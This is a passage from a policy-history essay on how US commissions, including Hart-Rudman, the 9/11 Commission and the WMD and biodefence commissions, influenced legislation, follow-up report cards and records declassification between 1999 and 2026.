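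The press took little interest. In 1999 Hart and the executive director, Charles Boyd, visited the editorial boards of three leading newspapers and, Boyd recalled, got "some serious yawns". In 2001 the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Washington Post* reported the proposed agency, but a consultant to the commission said the final report "got zero" from the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. *USA Today* ran a brief item about mathematics and science teaching. The commission was partly responsible. It had given a similar warning in 1999, it dated the attack only to "the next quarter century", and its recommendations covered most of the government. A *Los Angeles Times* reporter said afterwards that vague warnings of something bad "don't really tell you a lot".

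Congress held about half a dozen short hearings that touched on the report. At one, in April, Jon Kyl and Dianne Feinstein were the only members of their U.S. Senate subcommittee to attend. It was their third hearing in a year on terrorism and homeland defence, each on the findings of a different commission. The two senators agreed with the commissioners about the threat but doubted that Congress would support a major reorganisation. Rudman told them that some experts had said to the commission that people would never understand the danger "until it happens".

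Representative Mac Thornberry of Texas turned the proposal into a bill within seven weeks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Homeland Security Agency Act* (2001), which he introduced on 21 March, follows the report closely, and its opening findings reuse whole sentences from it. Thornberry added a requirement, not proposed by the commission, that the director tell Congress a year after enactment how far the agency had carried out the law. According to ProPublica's *H.R.1158*, the bill had 16 cosponsors from both parties, and its last major action was on 24 April, the day Thornberry argued for it before two House subcommittees in *Testimony of Congressman Mac Thornberry* (2001). After the September 11 attacks, Clarendon Live's *Thornberry condemns terrorist attack on US* (2001) still described the bill as under consideration in committee.

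The White House response is harder to judge, because the commissioners are the main witnesses to it. Annenberg relies heavily on them and was campaigning for one of their proposals. It recounts that Hart and Rudman briefed Rumsfeld, Secretary of State Colin Powell and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, in the spring, and got no commitment from any of them. Rudman later said the report had gone "into a dustbin at the White House". In May, Bush asked Vice President Dick Cheney to study terrorist threats and recommend improvements to homeland security, but Cheney's task force did not start work in earnest until just before September. The administration had started a new study of a question that the commission had spent more than two years on, rather than rejecting the commission's concern.

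Prompt action would probably not have prevented the attacks. Thornberry's bill was to take effect six months after enactment, so if Congress had passed it on the day he introduced it, the agency would have opened on 21 September, ten days after the attacks. Rudman said that adopting every recommendation immediately "probably wouldn't have made a difference." But an earlier start would have given the government some months of calm to plan the reorganisation and prepare for emergencies such as the anthrax letters of that autumn.

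### From the attacks to the Homeland Security Act

Ten days after the attacks, Hart and Rudman testified to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs alongside James Gilmore, the governor of Virginia. Gilmore chaired a panel that Congress had created in 1998 to examine how well the country could respond at home to terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Congress extended the panel, which issued five annual reports between 1999 and 2003. It recommended a National Office for Combating Terrorism in the White House, with power to write a strategy and review agencies' budgets but no direct control over their operations. Gilmore told the senators that no single agency could include everything relevant, and that a new one would have turf battles with the others.

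The president's first move was closer to Gilmore's idea than to Hart and Rudman's. On 8 October Bush created an Office of Homeland Security in the White House by executive order and put Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, in charge. Critics pointed out that Ridge had little or no operational power and would depend on borrowed staff. He also declined to testify before Congress, saying he was the president's personal adviser.

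Three days after the order, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Arlen Specter introduced a bill to create a full department. In May 2002 they combined it with a bill by Senator Bob Graham for a White House terrorism office much like the one Gilmore's panel had proposed. *National Homeland Security and Combating Terrorism Act of 2002* (2002), the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' report on the combined bill, describes the department as "modeled on the recommendations of the Hart-Rudman Commission".

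Bush announced his own plan for a department on 6 June 2002, two weeks after the committee took up that bill. He said that as many as a hundred agencies had some responsibility for homeland security and none had final accountability. The White House's *Text of a Bill to Establish A Department of Homeland Security* (2002) followed on 18 June. By the Congressional Research Service's chronology, the House passed its version on 26 July and the Senate passed an expanded one on 19 November. The House accepted the Senate's text three days later, according to the U.S. Congress' *Bill Summary & Status for the 107th Congress* (2002).

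### The proposed agency and the department

The table compares the commission's design with the department that Congress created in the U.S. Congress' *Homeland Security Act of 2002* (2002).

| Component | Commission's proposal | Department as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Director with cabinet rank | Cabinet secretary |
| FEMA | Core of the agency | Part of one directorate |
| Coast Guard | Moves in, stays distinct | Same |
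| Customs Service | Moves in, stays distinct | Moves in; Treasury keeps authority over revenue |
| Immigration | Border Patrol only | Enforcement and services, in separate bureaus |
| Airport security | No transfer | Transportation Security Administration moves in |
| Secret Service | No transfer | Moves in, stays distinct |
| Infrastructure and cyber security | Offices from Commerce and the FBI | Most of the same offices, others, and a new intelligence analysis unit |
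| Research | Small advisory office | Directorate with its own research agency |

The agency the commission proposed and the department Congress created differed most in purpose. The commission wanted a planning body with small central staffs and much of its daily work done in regional offices, while Congress created a large operating department. A department can direct its own parts, but as the Senate committee acknowledged, its secretary can't compel other cabinet members to make terrorism a priority. The committee had included Graham's White House office for that reason, but Congress dropped it from the final law and provided instead for a Homeland Security Council to advise the president.

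The commission had praised FEMA's work on natural disasters and expected the agency it proposed to strengthen that work. In the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA instead became one component among many, with terrorism as the main concern. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives saw this risk in 2002 and proposed amendments to keep FEMA independent, or at least intact with all its existing duties. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, Congress made FEMA a distinct entity within the department.

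The commission wanted to separate border control from services for immigrants, so it proposed moving only the Border Patrol into the new agency. Congress kept the separation but put both functions in the same department. The influence of the September 11 attacks is clearest in airport security. The commission had worried about ports, land borders, computer networks and weapons of mass destruction, and none of the agencies it wanted to move was responsible for screening air passengers. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration in November 2001 in response to the hijackings and moved it into the department a year later. The Secret Service and the larger research arm made the department bigger but did not change its basic design.

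### What the attacks caused and what the commission supplied

The commission proposed a homeland security department and Congress later created one, but nothing in the record suggests that Congress was about to do so before the attacks of September 2001. Thornberry's bill had stalled that April, and even sympathetic senators thought a major reorganisation unlikely. The report's other recommendations are a useful comparison because they came from the same commission and reached the same officials. The commission considered failures in research and education a greater threat than any conventional war it could imagine. It also wanted the president to abolish the National Economic Council, and Congress to merge its authorising and appropriating committees. No attack made either change urgent, and neither happened.

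But the attacks don't explain why Congress chose a department. Bush first tried a White House office and held to that approach for eight months. Senator Judd Gregg proposed a smaller agency for the borders alone, and I.M. Destler, a scholar at the University of Maryland, recommended combining a border agency of that kind with a stronger White House office. Proposals to merge the border agencies predated the commission's final report, so Congress might well have consolidated some of those agencies without the report. The Hart-Rudman plan had the advantage of being ready. It named the agencies to move, a member of Congress had already drafted it as legislation, and well-known former senators could defend it in public even though their commission had closed. Lieberman and Specter had their bill ready 30 days after the attacks.

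The plan's influence on the president is less certain. The claim that Bush had "reached the same conclusion" as the Senate sponsors comes from a committee that Lieberman chaired. Bush credited Ridge's experience and new information about the terrorists. The dates suggest but don't prove that pressure from Congress helped change his mind. Congress would almost certainly not have created the department in 2002 without the attacks. The commission made that response quicker to write and easier to defend, and it probably shifted the choice away from a White House coordinator.

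The Gilmore panel outlasted the Hart-Rudman Commission, but that did not give Congress a reason to prefer the panel's proposal. The commission closed in July 2001, while the panel was still working at the time of the September 11 attacks and published another report that December. Congress enacted much of the commission's plan, which called for a department with its own staff and budget, and left out the White House coordinating office that the panel had wanted.

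A finding that is taken up only when a crisis comes also has to be put into practice during that crisis. Phillip Anderson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, questioned whether it was wise to reorganise before the administration had a national strategy. The commission had recommended a strategy first and the agency second. Congress did not, however, adopt the commission's recommendation that each house give one select committee authority over all homeland security spending and oversight. Congress could have done this without anyone else's consent, but its members would have had to give up some of their own power. In the Congress of 2011–13, according to Annenberg, more than 100 committees and subcommittees claimed jurisdiction over the department, more than when Congress created it.

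## The 9/11 Commission: laws, follow-up and closed records

Congress created the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States (the 9/11 Commission) on 27 November 2002, two days after the law that established the Department of Homeland Security. Unlike the Hart-Rudman Commission, which had warned of an attack that few people expected, it explained one that the public had watched on television, and people were waiting for its report. Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies within five months of the report and passed a second law on the commission's recommendations in 2007. Congress did much less to follow the advice about its own committees, and in 2026 the government was still declassifying papers that the commission had wanted opened to the public in 2009.

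### The charter, the money and the extension

The commission's charter is Title VI of the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003*. It gave the commission ten members, none serving in government and no more than five from one party. President George W. Bush chose the chairman, and Democratic leaders in Congress chose the vice chairman. The commission could issue a subpoena if those two agreed or if six members voted for it, so neither party could issue one alone. Its report was due on 27 May 2004, 18 months after enactment. The commission would then have 60 days to close down, during which it could testify to congressional committees and distribute the report.

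The commission had to begin by reviewing the work of the Joint Inquiry, an earlier investigation by the House and Senate intelligence committees. According to the Levin Center (2022), the Joint Inquiry was mainly meant to establish what the intelligence agencies had known or should have known before the attacks. The commission could pursue anything the inquiry had missed or left incomplete, and could also examine aviation, border control, diplomacy, terrorist finance and Congress's own oversight.

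The commission lost some of its 18 months to early setbacks. Bush's choice for chairman, Henry Kissinger, and the Democrats' choice for vice chairman, George Mitchell, both resigned within a month over potential conflicts of interest, according to *Birth of the 9/11 Commission*. Thomas Kean, a Republican former governor of New Jersey, and Lee Hamilton, a Democratic former congressman, replaced them.

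The commission's charter provided only $3 million, from the intelligence budget. By March 2003 Kean and Hamilton were warning that the money would run out in August, nine months before the report was due, and all ten members asked for $11 million more. Time (2003) reported that the White House had brushed off the request. Senators Joseph Lieberman and John McCain, who had written the Senate legislation for a commission, took the request to the Appropriations Committee in a letter reprinted in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Lieberman Seeks Funds To Keep 9-11 Commision* (2003). A week later the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed moving $9 million to the commission from the Small Business Administration (*House Document 108-61*, 2003). Congress provided extra money in a wartime spending law on 16 April, about a month after the request. The EMP Commission never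 had senators of that standing publicly pressing for its funding.

In March 2004, ten weeks before the commission's deadline, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 108-207* (2004) extended its time to report from 18 months to 20, allowed it up to $1 million more and cut the closing period after the report from 60 days to 30. The deadline for the report moved from 27 May to 27 July, but the deadline for closing moved only from 26 July to 26 August, so half of the extra time for the investigation was taken from the time for handing over the results. The commission submitted its report on 22 July and closed on 21 August.

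### The report and the law of 2004

The report came out less than four months before a presidential election. Both leading candidates and most members of Congress endorsed the recommendations, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *9/11 lessons not learned*. The report became a national best seller and did not blame Bush or his predecessor, Bill Clinton, for the missteps that contributed to the attacks, as American City & County's *More F’s Than A’s* noted. The absence of blame made the report easier to endorse, because neither party had to concede anything about its own president.

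The charter required only a majority for each recommendation, but all five Republicans and all five Democrats signed the report without dissent. A legislator who opposed a proposal therefore couldn't quote a dissenting commissioner from his own party. Relatives of the victims added to the pressure. They had campaigned for an independent investigation before the commission existed, and the commission kept family liaisons in its front office. A member of Congress could drop a technical report on the power grid without anyone noticing, but the victims' relatives would notice if this report was dropped. These influences worked at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

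The commission's central proposals were a single director over all the intelligence agencies and a national counterterrorism centre that would pool what the agencies knew and plan joint operations. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which Bush signed on 17 December 2004, created both, but gave the director less control over the agencies' money and staff than the commission had wanted. In a statement reported by EHS Today, Kean and Hamilton called the law the most sweeping reform of the intelligence agencies since 1947.

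By then the commission had been closed for almost four months. Its members were still working for the recommendations, but as private citizens.

### The Public Discourse Project

After the commission closed, all ten members formed the 9/11 Public Discourse Project. Domestic Preparedness reported that it was a privately funded nonprofit. Government Executive's *Bureaucracy hinders 9/11 commission recommendations* (2006) describes an office on Dupont Circle in Washington with a "tiny staff". The Project had no charter, and nobody in government had to answer it, but reporters still recognised its ten members' names from the commission's report.

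The Project set out to educate the public about terrorism and to check what had become of the commission's 41 recommendations. At first it rated progress with phrases that are hard to order from best to worst. ASIS International's *9/11 Commission Dismayed by Inaction* (2005) reports that a 2005 assessment of 28 recommendations found "unsatisfactory progress" on five, "insufficient progress" on one and "minimal progress" on 13.

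On 5 December 2005 it switched to school grades. Its five-page final report centred on a single page that graded all 41 recommendations (Falkenrath, *9/11 Commission*, 2005). The average was 1.77 on a scale where an A is worth 4, or about a C-minus, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Commission Grades Government on 9/11 Reforms* (2005). The table gives some of the grades, taken from that article and Fox News' *Former Sept. 11 Panel Gives U.S. Bad Report Card*.

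| Grade | Subjects |
|---|---|
| A-minus | Curbing terrorist finance (the only A of any kind) |
| B | National Counterterrorism Center; biometric entry and exit system; Afghanistan |
| D | Border security; reform of intelligence oversight; keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists |
| F | Airline passenger screening; publishing the total intelligence budget; handling of detainees |
| F, which a pending bill could raise | Two further recommendations |

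The grades were easy to report. Jamie Gorelick, one of the former commissioners, said, "No parent would be happy with this report card," and Bush's national security adviser had to reply that the president was committed to most of the recommendations. The two conditional Fs were shrewd because Congress could see exactly which votes would improve its marks. But a letter grade doesn't show who is responsible. The president, a department or Congress could have been at fault for the D for border security, and each could treat it as somebody else's grade.

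The Project also had less access to information than the commission had. Under the charter, "all the authorities of this title" ended with the commission, including the powers to issue subpoenas and request information from any federal agency. The former commissioners could still consult some of their old evidence. In a letter of 20 August 2004, the day before it closed, the 9/11 Commission asked the National Archives to keep its files open to the ten members and eight named staff, although reading the classified ones still required a clearance. The files ended in August 2004, so they did not cover what agencies did afterward.

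Agencies could now decline to help the Project, which limited some grades more than others. Anyone could see whether the intelligence budget was public or whether a bill had passed. But the Project needed internal documents or officials willing to talk to find out whether the CIA and the FBI had started to share reports. A failing grade based on public evidence is fairly reliable. The better grades deserve more caution, because an outsider could confirm that the National Counterterrorism Center had opened but could not judge how well it worked.

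Congress later ordered an official follow-up review, but only of the FBI. The 9/11 Review Commission reported to the FBI's director in 2015. One chapter of its report described a further FBI investigation connected with the attacks. Papers from that investigation were still classified when President Biden ordered declassification reviews in 2021, so a private group could hardly have examined it.

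### The law of 2007 and what it left undone

The second law, the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act, became law on 3 August 2007. Democrats had campaigned in 2006 on enacting the rest of the recommendations and made this the first bill of the new House. It required the government to publish the total national intelligence budget, one of the subjects that had received an F. It also dealt with smaller proposals. The commission had endorsed ANSI/NFPA 1600, a private standard for how companies should prepare for emergencies, and the definitions in the Homeland Security Act, as published by Justia, now cite it as an example of a voluntary standard.

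The report card probably helped by providing a current list of unfinished work. The change of majority was surely the larger cause, because the Project had published the same list twenty months earlier, under a Republican Congress. Without the Project, though, the new majority would have had to work out what was left to do. The Congressional Research Service had published a 73-page account of implementation in December 2006, but it was organized by policy theme rather than by individual recommendation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Implementing the 9/11 Commission Recommendations, Or Not*.

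The Bipartisan Policy Center, a private think tank, continued the Project's count. Its *Tenth Anniversary Report Card* found that nine of the 41 recommendations remained unfinished in 2011. Most of the others had become law or taken effect through executive orders.

### Why Congress did not reorganise its own committees

Congress passed two large laws on the commission's advice, but it did not follow the recommendation to create a single, principal point of oversight for homeland security. When the commission called the existing system "dysfunctional", 88 committees and subcommittees had some authority over the Department of Homeland Security. By 2011 the number had risen to 108, the Christian Science Monitor reported.

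The House established a permanent homeland security committee in January 2005, and the Senate renamed its Governmental Affairs Committee and gave it responsibility for homeland security. But older committees kept the parts of the department they already supervised, such as the Coast Guard. The Project's D was for a separate recommendation, on oversight of the intelligence agencies, which met the same resistance.

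The commissioners had expected this. "Few things are more difficult to change in Washington than congressional committee jurisdiction," they wrote. Each chamber makes its own rules, so a president who supported the change could not order it. It needed the votes of members who stood to lose influence. A seat on a committee with authority over the department gives a member of Congress influence over its spending and a chance to question its officials on television, and 88 panels were involved. The change would mainly have helped the department, which would have had fewer hearings to prepare for and fewer reports to write.

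Reorganising the intelligence agencies was painful too, but for people outside Congress. The reorganisation was also enough to satisfy most voters. A candidate could truthfully say he had voted for the 9/11 Commission's reforms, and very few constituents would ask about committee jurisdiction.

There is a reasonable case against consolidation. A committee that has supervised the Coast Guard for decades knows more about it than a new one would, and a second committee sometimes catches what the first has missed. This might justify keeping a dozen panels, but it's hard to see how it justifies adding twenty to the 88. Congress made no advance commitment about its committees, as it had about military base closures. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) review of how the government carried out the recommendations was published in August, 22 years after the report, and still has a separate section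 on the subject.

### The records after 2004

In its letter of 20 August 2004, the commission transferred its files to the National Archives and asked the Archives to open them from 2 January 2009. Until then, the Archives was to review everything not yet public and refer classified papers to the agencies they came from, so that those agencies could declassify them by the same date "or as soon thereafter as is possible". According to the National Archives' *9/11 Commission Records*, the collection holds about 570 cubic feet of paper, including summaries of more than 1,200 interviews, as well as some 1,700 audiovisual items and over a terabyte of electronic files. The Archives also keeps the commission's website exactly as it stood on the closing day, so readers did not have to search for private copies as they did after the EMP Commission ended.

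In January 2009 the Archives opened about a third of the commission's paper records. The National Archives' *The 9/11 Commission Records* gives the share as 35 percent, but also gives the volume opened as 160 of 570 cubic feet, which is 28 percent. The staff could not get through everything in time and gave priority to documents the commission had written. That was sensible, since copies of most other documents presumably exist in the agencies' files.

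In 2011 Reuters found that the vast majority of the investigative records were still sealed, in a report carried by Talking Points Memo as *National Archives Sits on 9/11 Commission Records*. According to the full text, reposted by Infowarrior as *National Archives sits on 9/11 Commission records*, this was because the Archives had never sent the classified papers to the agencies. An Archives official saw little point in sending them because the agencies were already swamped with much older records, partly due to a presidential order on papers more than 25 years old. Kean told Reuters that at least 60 percent of the classified documents he had read as chairman had no reason to be classified.

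The official may well have been right about the backlog, but the commission's request had no legal force, and by 2009 the commission no longer existed and could not object. The Archives has since stopped processing the unreleased records in order and now does so only when someone asks for a particular document.

The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the commission's files, so a researcher who wants a classified document has to request a mandatory declassification review. A request can take years, according to the National Archives' *9/11 Commission FAQs*, because each agency whose information appears in the document must review it. The last appeal goes to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Some papers are closed for other reasons. The commission got interviews with New York's firefighters and other emergency workers by promising the city to keep the interviews confidential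 for at least 25 years, so they will stay closed until at least about 2028.

### Declassification from 2021 to 2026

Most of the later progress came from the Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress set up to advise the president on releasing historically important records. According to the timeline in its *Backlogs, Bottlenecks, and Delay* (2025), the board began asking for the commission's files in 2008. It eventually concentrated on two items: the commission's 7,000-word summary of the information about al-Qaeda given to Clinton and Bush in the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence digest, and a set of interviews with senior officials of both administrations.

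On 3 September 2021 Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14040* (2021), which sets a broad policy that information from the government's investigation of the attacks "should now be disclosed" unless there are the strongest reasons against it. The reviews it orders are narrower. They cover FBI investigations and papers that the government had withheld in a lawsuit by victims' families against Saudi Arabia, and the order doesn't name the commission's files. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026) says that Biden had "directed" the release of the summary, but the order's text contains no such direction.

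The order set deadlines of 8 to 180 days for the FBI papers and required a report to the intelligence committees justifying each refusal. The FBI released a number of documents. The commission had requested much the same kind of review in its 2004 letter, but it closed the next day and could not set deadlines for agencies, as a president can.

The board requested the summary through the ordinary procedure. In 2021 it filed a request with the George W. Bush Presidential Library, which holds the document, and in 2022 it appealed to the interagency panel. That November the panel released a redacted record of the commission's interview with Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney, but the appeal on the summary was still pending in September 2025. On 30 June 2026 the board wrote to President Trump about the summary and five of the interviews, and the National Security Council then directed the panel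 to review them. The panel finished by 11 September, the 25th anniversary of the attacks, when the government published all six items, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026).

The appeal had been open for four years, and the release came ten weeks after the letter. The summary can be read in half an hour, so the difficulty of the text can't explain much of the wait. Several agencies had to agree to the release, and none had a reason to hurry until the White House asked.

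The five interviews were with Condoleezza Rice, Samuel Berger, Richard Clarke, George Tenet and Michael Scheuer. The interviews with Clinton and his vice president, Al Gore, apparently remain closed. On the same day, the CIA declassified 71 items from the daily briefs. The commission used some of these as sources for its summary, but they are the agency's own records. According to *PIDB Executive Session held on September 16, 2026* (brogers, 2026), the board discussed its next steps on 16 September.

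Public arguments about secret 9/11 papers often concern the "28 pages", a chapter of the Joint Inquiry's December 2002 report rather than a commission record. The chapter covered possible foreign support for the hijackers, including from people connected to the Saudi government. The two intelligence committees wrote it before the 9/11 Commission started work. It stayed classified until July 2016, when Congress published it with some passages blacked out. Its release did not open any of the commission's files, which go through a separate review, one document at a time.

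Many of the victims' families now want a third group of records, the government's evidence about Saudi officials and the hijackers. In 2004 the commission found no evidence that the Saudi government as an institution had funded al-Qaeda, but it left open whether charities with Saudi government sponsorship had done so. CBS News' *Blanche vows to release more 9/11 documents* reported that the CIA's new release does not contain the records the families want. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised on 14 September 2026 to release more documents but gave no date.

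## The commission on weapons of mass destruction and its private successors

The 2007 law on the 9/11 Commission's unimplemented recommendations also created a commission on how to keep terrorists from getting weapons of mass destruction. People usually call it the Graham-Talent commission, after its chairman, Bob Graham, and its vice chairman, Jim Talent, both former senators. Congress later gave it an extra year to promote its recommendations. When that year ended, the two men continued the work privately, and since 2014 a second private body has worked on many of the same issues.

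### A charter with a named addressee

The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 110–53* (2007) gave the commission nine members, all chosen by congressional leaders, and called for a strategy and "concrete recommendations". Congress was mainly concerned with nuclear weapons. It told the commission to focus particularly on securing nuclear material around the world and wanted members with experience in nonproliferation or arms control.

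The same law created a White House coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, subject to Senate confirmation. The coordinator was to write a national strategy with measurable milestones, oversee its budget, consult the commission regularly and "strive to implement" the commission's recommendations. The EMP and 9/11 commissions had no such official. Even so, Congress did not impose a duty to respond to the commission.

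The Bush administration ignored the post that Congress had created to receive the commission's advice, according to the Council for Livable World's *Experts respond to WMD report* (2008). In December 2008, sixteen months after the law passed, the commission asked the incoming Obama administration to appoint a national security aide to coordinate work against proliferation (The Washington Times, 2008). The proposed job was much the same as the post Congress had already created.

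Congressional leaders had until 1 November 2007 to choose the commission's members. SpaceWar's *Commission On Prevention Of WMD Proliferation And Terrorism* (2008) reported their choices on 20 May 2008, more than six months after the deadline. The delay did not shorten the commission's working time, because its charter allowed 180 days from the members' appointment.

### The forecast

The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism published *World at Risk* (2008) on 2 December. It made 13 recommendations, divided into 49 actions. Arms Control Wonk's *WMD Terrorism Commission Report* (2008) criticized it for running to more than a hundred pages without making an argument, unlike a famous 22-page report of 1965. *World at Risk* also made a forecast, which was much easier to report than the 49 actions.

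The commission believed that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". It thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, publicly endorsed the assessment within a month.

Graham and Talent (2010) explained in *Hearing on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Prevention and Preparedness Act* why they worried more about biological weapons. Many suitable germs occur in nature, the equipment for growing and spreading them also has ordinary uses, and a group that made one batch could make another and attack again within weeks. American troops in Afghanistan had also captured two al-Qaeda facilities for such weapons that intelligence agencies had not known about.

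By the end of 2013 no terrorist group had exploded a nuclear weapon or caused mass casualties with a biological one. In April 2013 a Mississippi man posted letters containing ricin, a plant toxin, to President Obama and two others, and hurt nobody. Those letters might count under a generous reading of the forecast, which set no minimum number of victims. But in January 2010 the commission had said it expected an attack that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies", and no such attack occurred.

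The forecast applied only if the world failed to act decisively. If the world had acted, the commission could have claimed that its warning had worked. But in its own report card, the commission found no urgency in Washington about a large biological attack, so the condition does not excuse the failed forecast.

Still, one miss is weak evidence about a forecaster. "More likely than not" covers any probability above 50 percent. If the commission meant 55 percent and a sceptic had said 5 percent, a reader who had trusted both equally should now favour the sceptic by about two to one, which is a real but modest loss of credibility. The commission's leaders made the loss worse by dropping their caveats. In the report card they wrote that planners must assume that what was likely "WILL occur", and by April 2010 they were telling Congress that the forecast concerned an attack on "a major city",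 a phrase the original didn't contain.

How much the missed forecast hurt the commission's advice is harder to establish. In 2010 Graham and Talent were already answering commentators who dismissed biological weapons because hardly anyone had used them, and after 2013 those commentators could cite several more quiet years. The commission could have defended most of its biological recommendations without a dated forecast, because faster vaccine production and better disease surveillance also help in natural epidemics. In 2009, for example, H1N1 influenza had peaked before most Americans could get a vaccine.

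### The report card of January 2010

Under its charter, the commission would have closed 60 days after its report, around the end of January 2009, less than two weeks into Obama's presidency. Congress instead authorised another year for it to help put its recommendations into practice. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism called this "unprecedented". Congress had extended other commissions, but they had mostly used the extra time to study the problem.

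The main product of the extra year was the report card that the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) sent to the president and congressional leaders on 26 January. The 9/11 commissioners had issued their grades as private citizens, but this commission still had its legal mandate. It gave 17 grades on the subjects it considered most urgent. Graham and Talent consulted the other members but decided the grades themselves.

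| Grade | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fully adopted, or significant steps towards a long-term goal | Review of security for dangerous germs; strategy for tracing the source of an attack |
| B | Serious action, not yet complete | Action plan on the Biological Weapons Convention |
| C | Initial steps, much more needed | Disease surveillance |
| D | Limited initial steps, such as action by one committee of Congress | Oversight of high-containment laboratories |
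| F | No attention or action | Rapid response to a biological attack; congressional oversight; recruiting security experts |
| Incomplete | Too early to judge | Pakistan |

*U.S. still unprepared for major biological terrorist attack, report says* (Warrick, 2010) gives the failing grades for the White House and Congress in its opening paragraphs. The F on biological response got the most attention, but it's hard to reconcile with the commission's own grade definitions, under which the government had earned at least a D. The report card mentions a federal fund for developing vaccines and drugs. Congress had given it less than a tenth of the $3.4 billion a year that the work was expected to cost, which is a poor effort but more than none. A month earlier, Obama had signed an order on distributing medicines after an attack.

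Graham and Talent seem to have based some grades on how weak the country's defences were, rather than on how much the government had done. They based others on whether the government had followed the commission's recommendations. The review of germ security earned an A because the commission had asked for a review and the government had completed one, although the report card adds that "reports and reviews alone will not protect us". The A is therefore hard to compare with the F, which was given for a medical system that was still unfinished.

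The government had no duty to respond. In his State of the Union address the next evening, Obama promised an initiative to respond faster to bioterrorism and infectious disease. That was the closest the commission got to an official answer, though officials had presumably been preparing the initiative before they saw the grades. In its report card, the commission had credited the administration with much more urgency about nuclear terrorism, which Congress had emphasised in the charter.

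Congress did less. In 2009, a Senate committee approved a bill based on the recommendations. In June 2010, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction Prevention and Preparedness Act of 2010* (2010) gave the background to a House version. Neither bill became law.

The commission had explained what would raise several of the grades, but its mandate ended on 26 February 2010, a month after the report card, so it could not update them.

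### From a private centre to a private commission

By the time Graham and Talent testified on the House bill in April 2010, they had set up the WMD Center, a nonprofit research group, to keep monitoring the recommendations. They liked most of what they had heard of the bill but objected to an important provision that gave the Department of Homeland Security the job of inspecting the most dangerous laboratories. The commission wanted the Department of Health and Human Services in charge. If the work had stopped in February, the committee might not have heard that objection from anyone who could speak for the commission.

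In October 2011 the WMD Center's *Bio-Response Report Card* reassessed the country's response to biological events, which had earlier received a single F. It graded several kinds of response separately, for events of different sizes. CIDRAP's *Biodefense report card says US still unprepared* reports that many of the grades were Ds and Fs, and that the centre told readers not to average them. Separate grades were better than a single F because officials could see which part of the response was failing and in what kind of emergency.

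The second private body began in 2014 as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense and later became the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. No law created it, and it had no formal link to Graham and Talent's commission. Its first report, *A National Blueprint for Biodefense*, published by the Hudson Institute in October 2015, nevertheless placed the panel in a line of official bodies by counting the years since the Hart-Rudman and 9/11 commissions reported.

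Its founding chairmen were Joseph Lieberman, who had sponsored the Senate bills for the homeland security department and the 9/11 Commission, and Tom Ridge, the department's first secretary. Another member, Tom Daschle, was Senate majority leader when an anthrax letter reached his office in 2001. These members had spent more than a decade on the problem and knew which proposals Congress had already ignored.

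### One recommendation, from report to strategy

The history of the national biodefence strategy shows how much influence a private body's advice can have. Obama signed a National Strategy for Countering Biological Threats in November 2009. Graham and Talent praised it, but it dealt mainly with prevention. In their report card two months later, they still found no national plan for coordinating the response to an attack. In October 2015 the private panel recommended a single strategy covering all of biodefence.

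Congress required a national biodefense strategy in the National Defense Authorization Act of December 2016, 14 months after the recommendation, and made the Departments of Defense, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, and Agriculture jointly responsible for it. The Trump administration published the National Biodefense Strategy 21 months later, in September 2018, and the Biden administration replaced it in October 2022.

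Much of the evidence that the panel caused this comes from its successor, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. In *The National Blueprint for Biodefense*, its updated 2024 report, the commission thanks the White House and Congress for adopting many of its earlier recommendations in laws and orders. The dates are consistent with that, but the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 had also given legislators a reason to act.

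The proposal was also unusually easy to accept because four departments could write a strategy without surrendering any powers, and anyone could see whether they had published it. Turning the strategy into working defences was much harder. Covid-19 reached the United States sixteen months after publication, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense concluded that the country had been "caught unprepared".

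### What private continuation gained and lost

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's 2024 report describes a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which politicians and funders briefly take an intense interest in biological threats and then move on, according to Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024). A temporary official commission tends to exist only during the panic. The private commission has no end date, and it had issued 14 reports by 2024. Its *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021) reviewed what had happened since its 2015 recommendations, and the 2024 report revised them. It could do this follow-up without anyone first persuading Congress to revive it, as the EMP Commission's supporters had to do.

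A body without an end date can still run out of money. In its 2021 report, the commission thanks its donors and the Hudson Institute, a think tank that served as its fiscal sponsor. In 2025 it moved to another think tank, the Atlantic Council. Its institutional memory also depends heavily on a few people, one of whom, Lieberman, died in 2024.

Like the 9/11 commissioners' private project, these bodies had no legal right to agencies' information and depended on officials who were willing to talk. The biodefence commission seems to have found many, since it thanked staff at the National Security Council and other White House offices in its 2024 report. However, a new administration could stop cooperating at any time.

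The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has no official addressee either. It opened its 2021 report with a letter to the president, Congress and the American people, though none of them had requested the report. After its 2024 report, it published proposals for congressional hearings on all 36 recommendations, according to the Atlantic Council's *About the commission*. Committee chairmen can base hearings on these proposals but don't have to.

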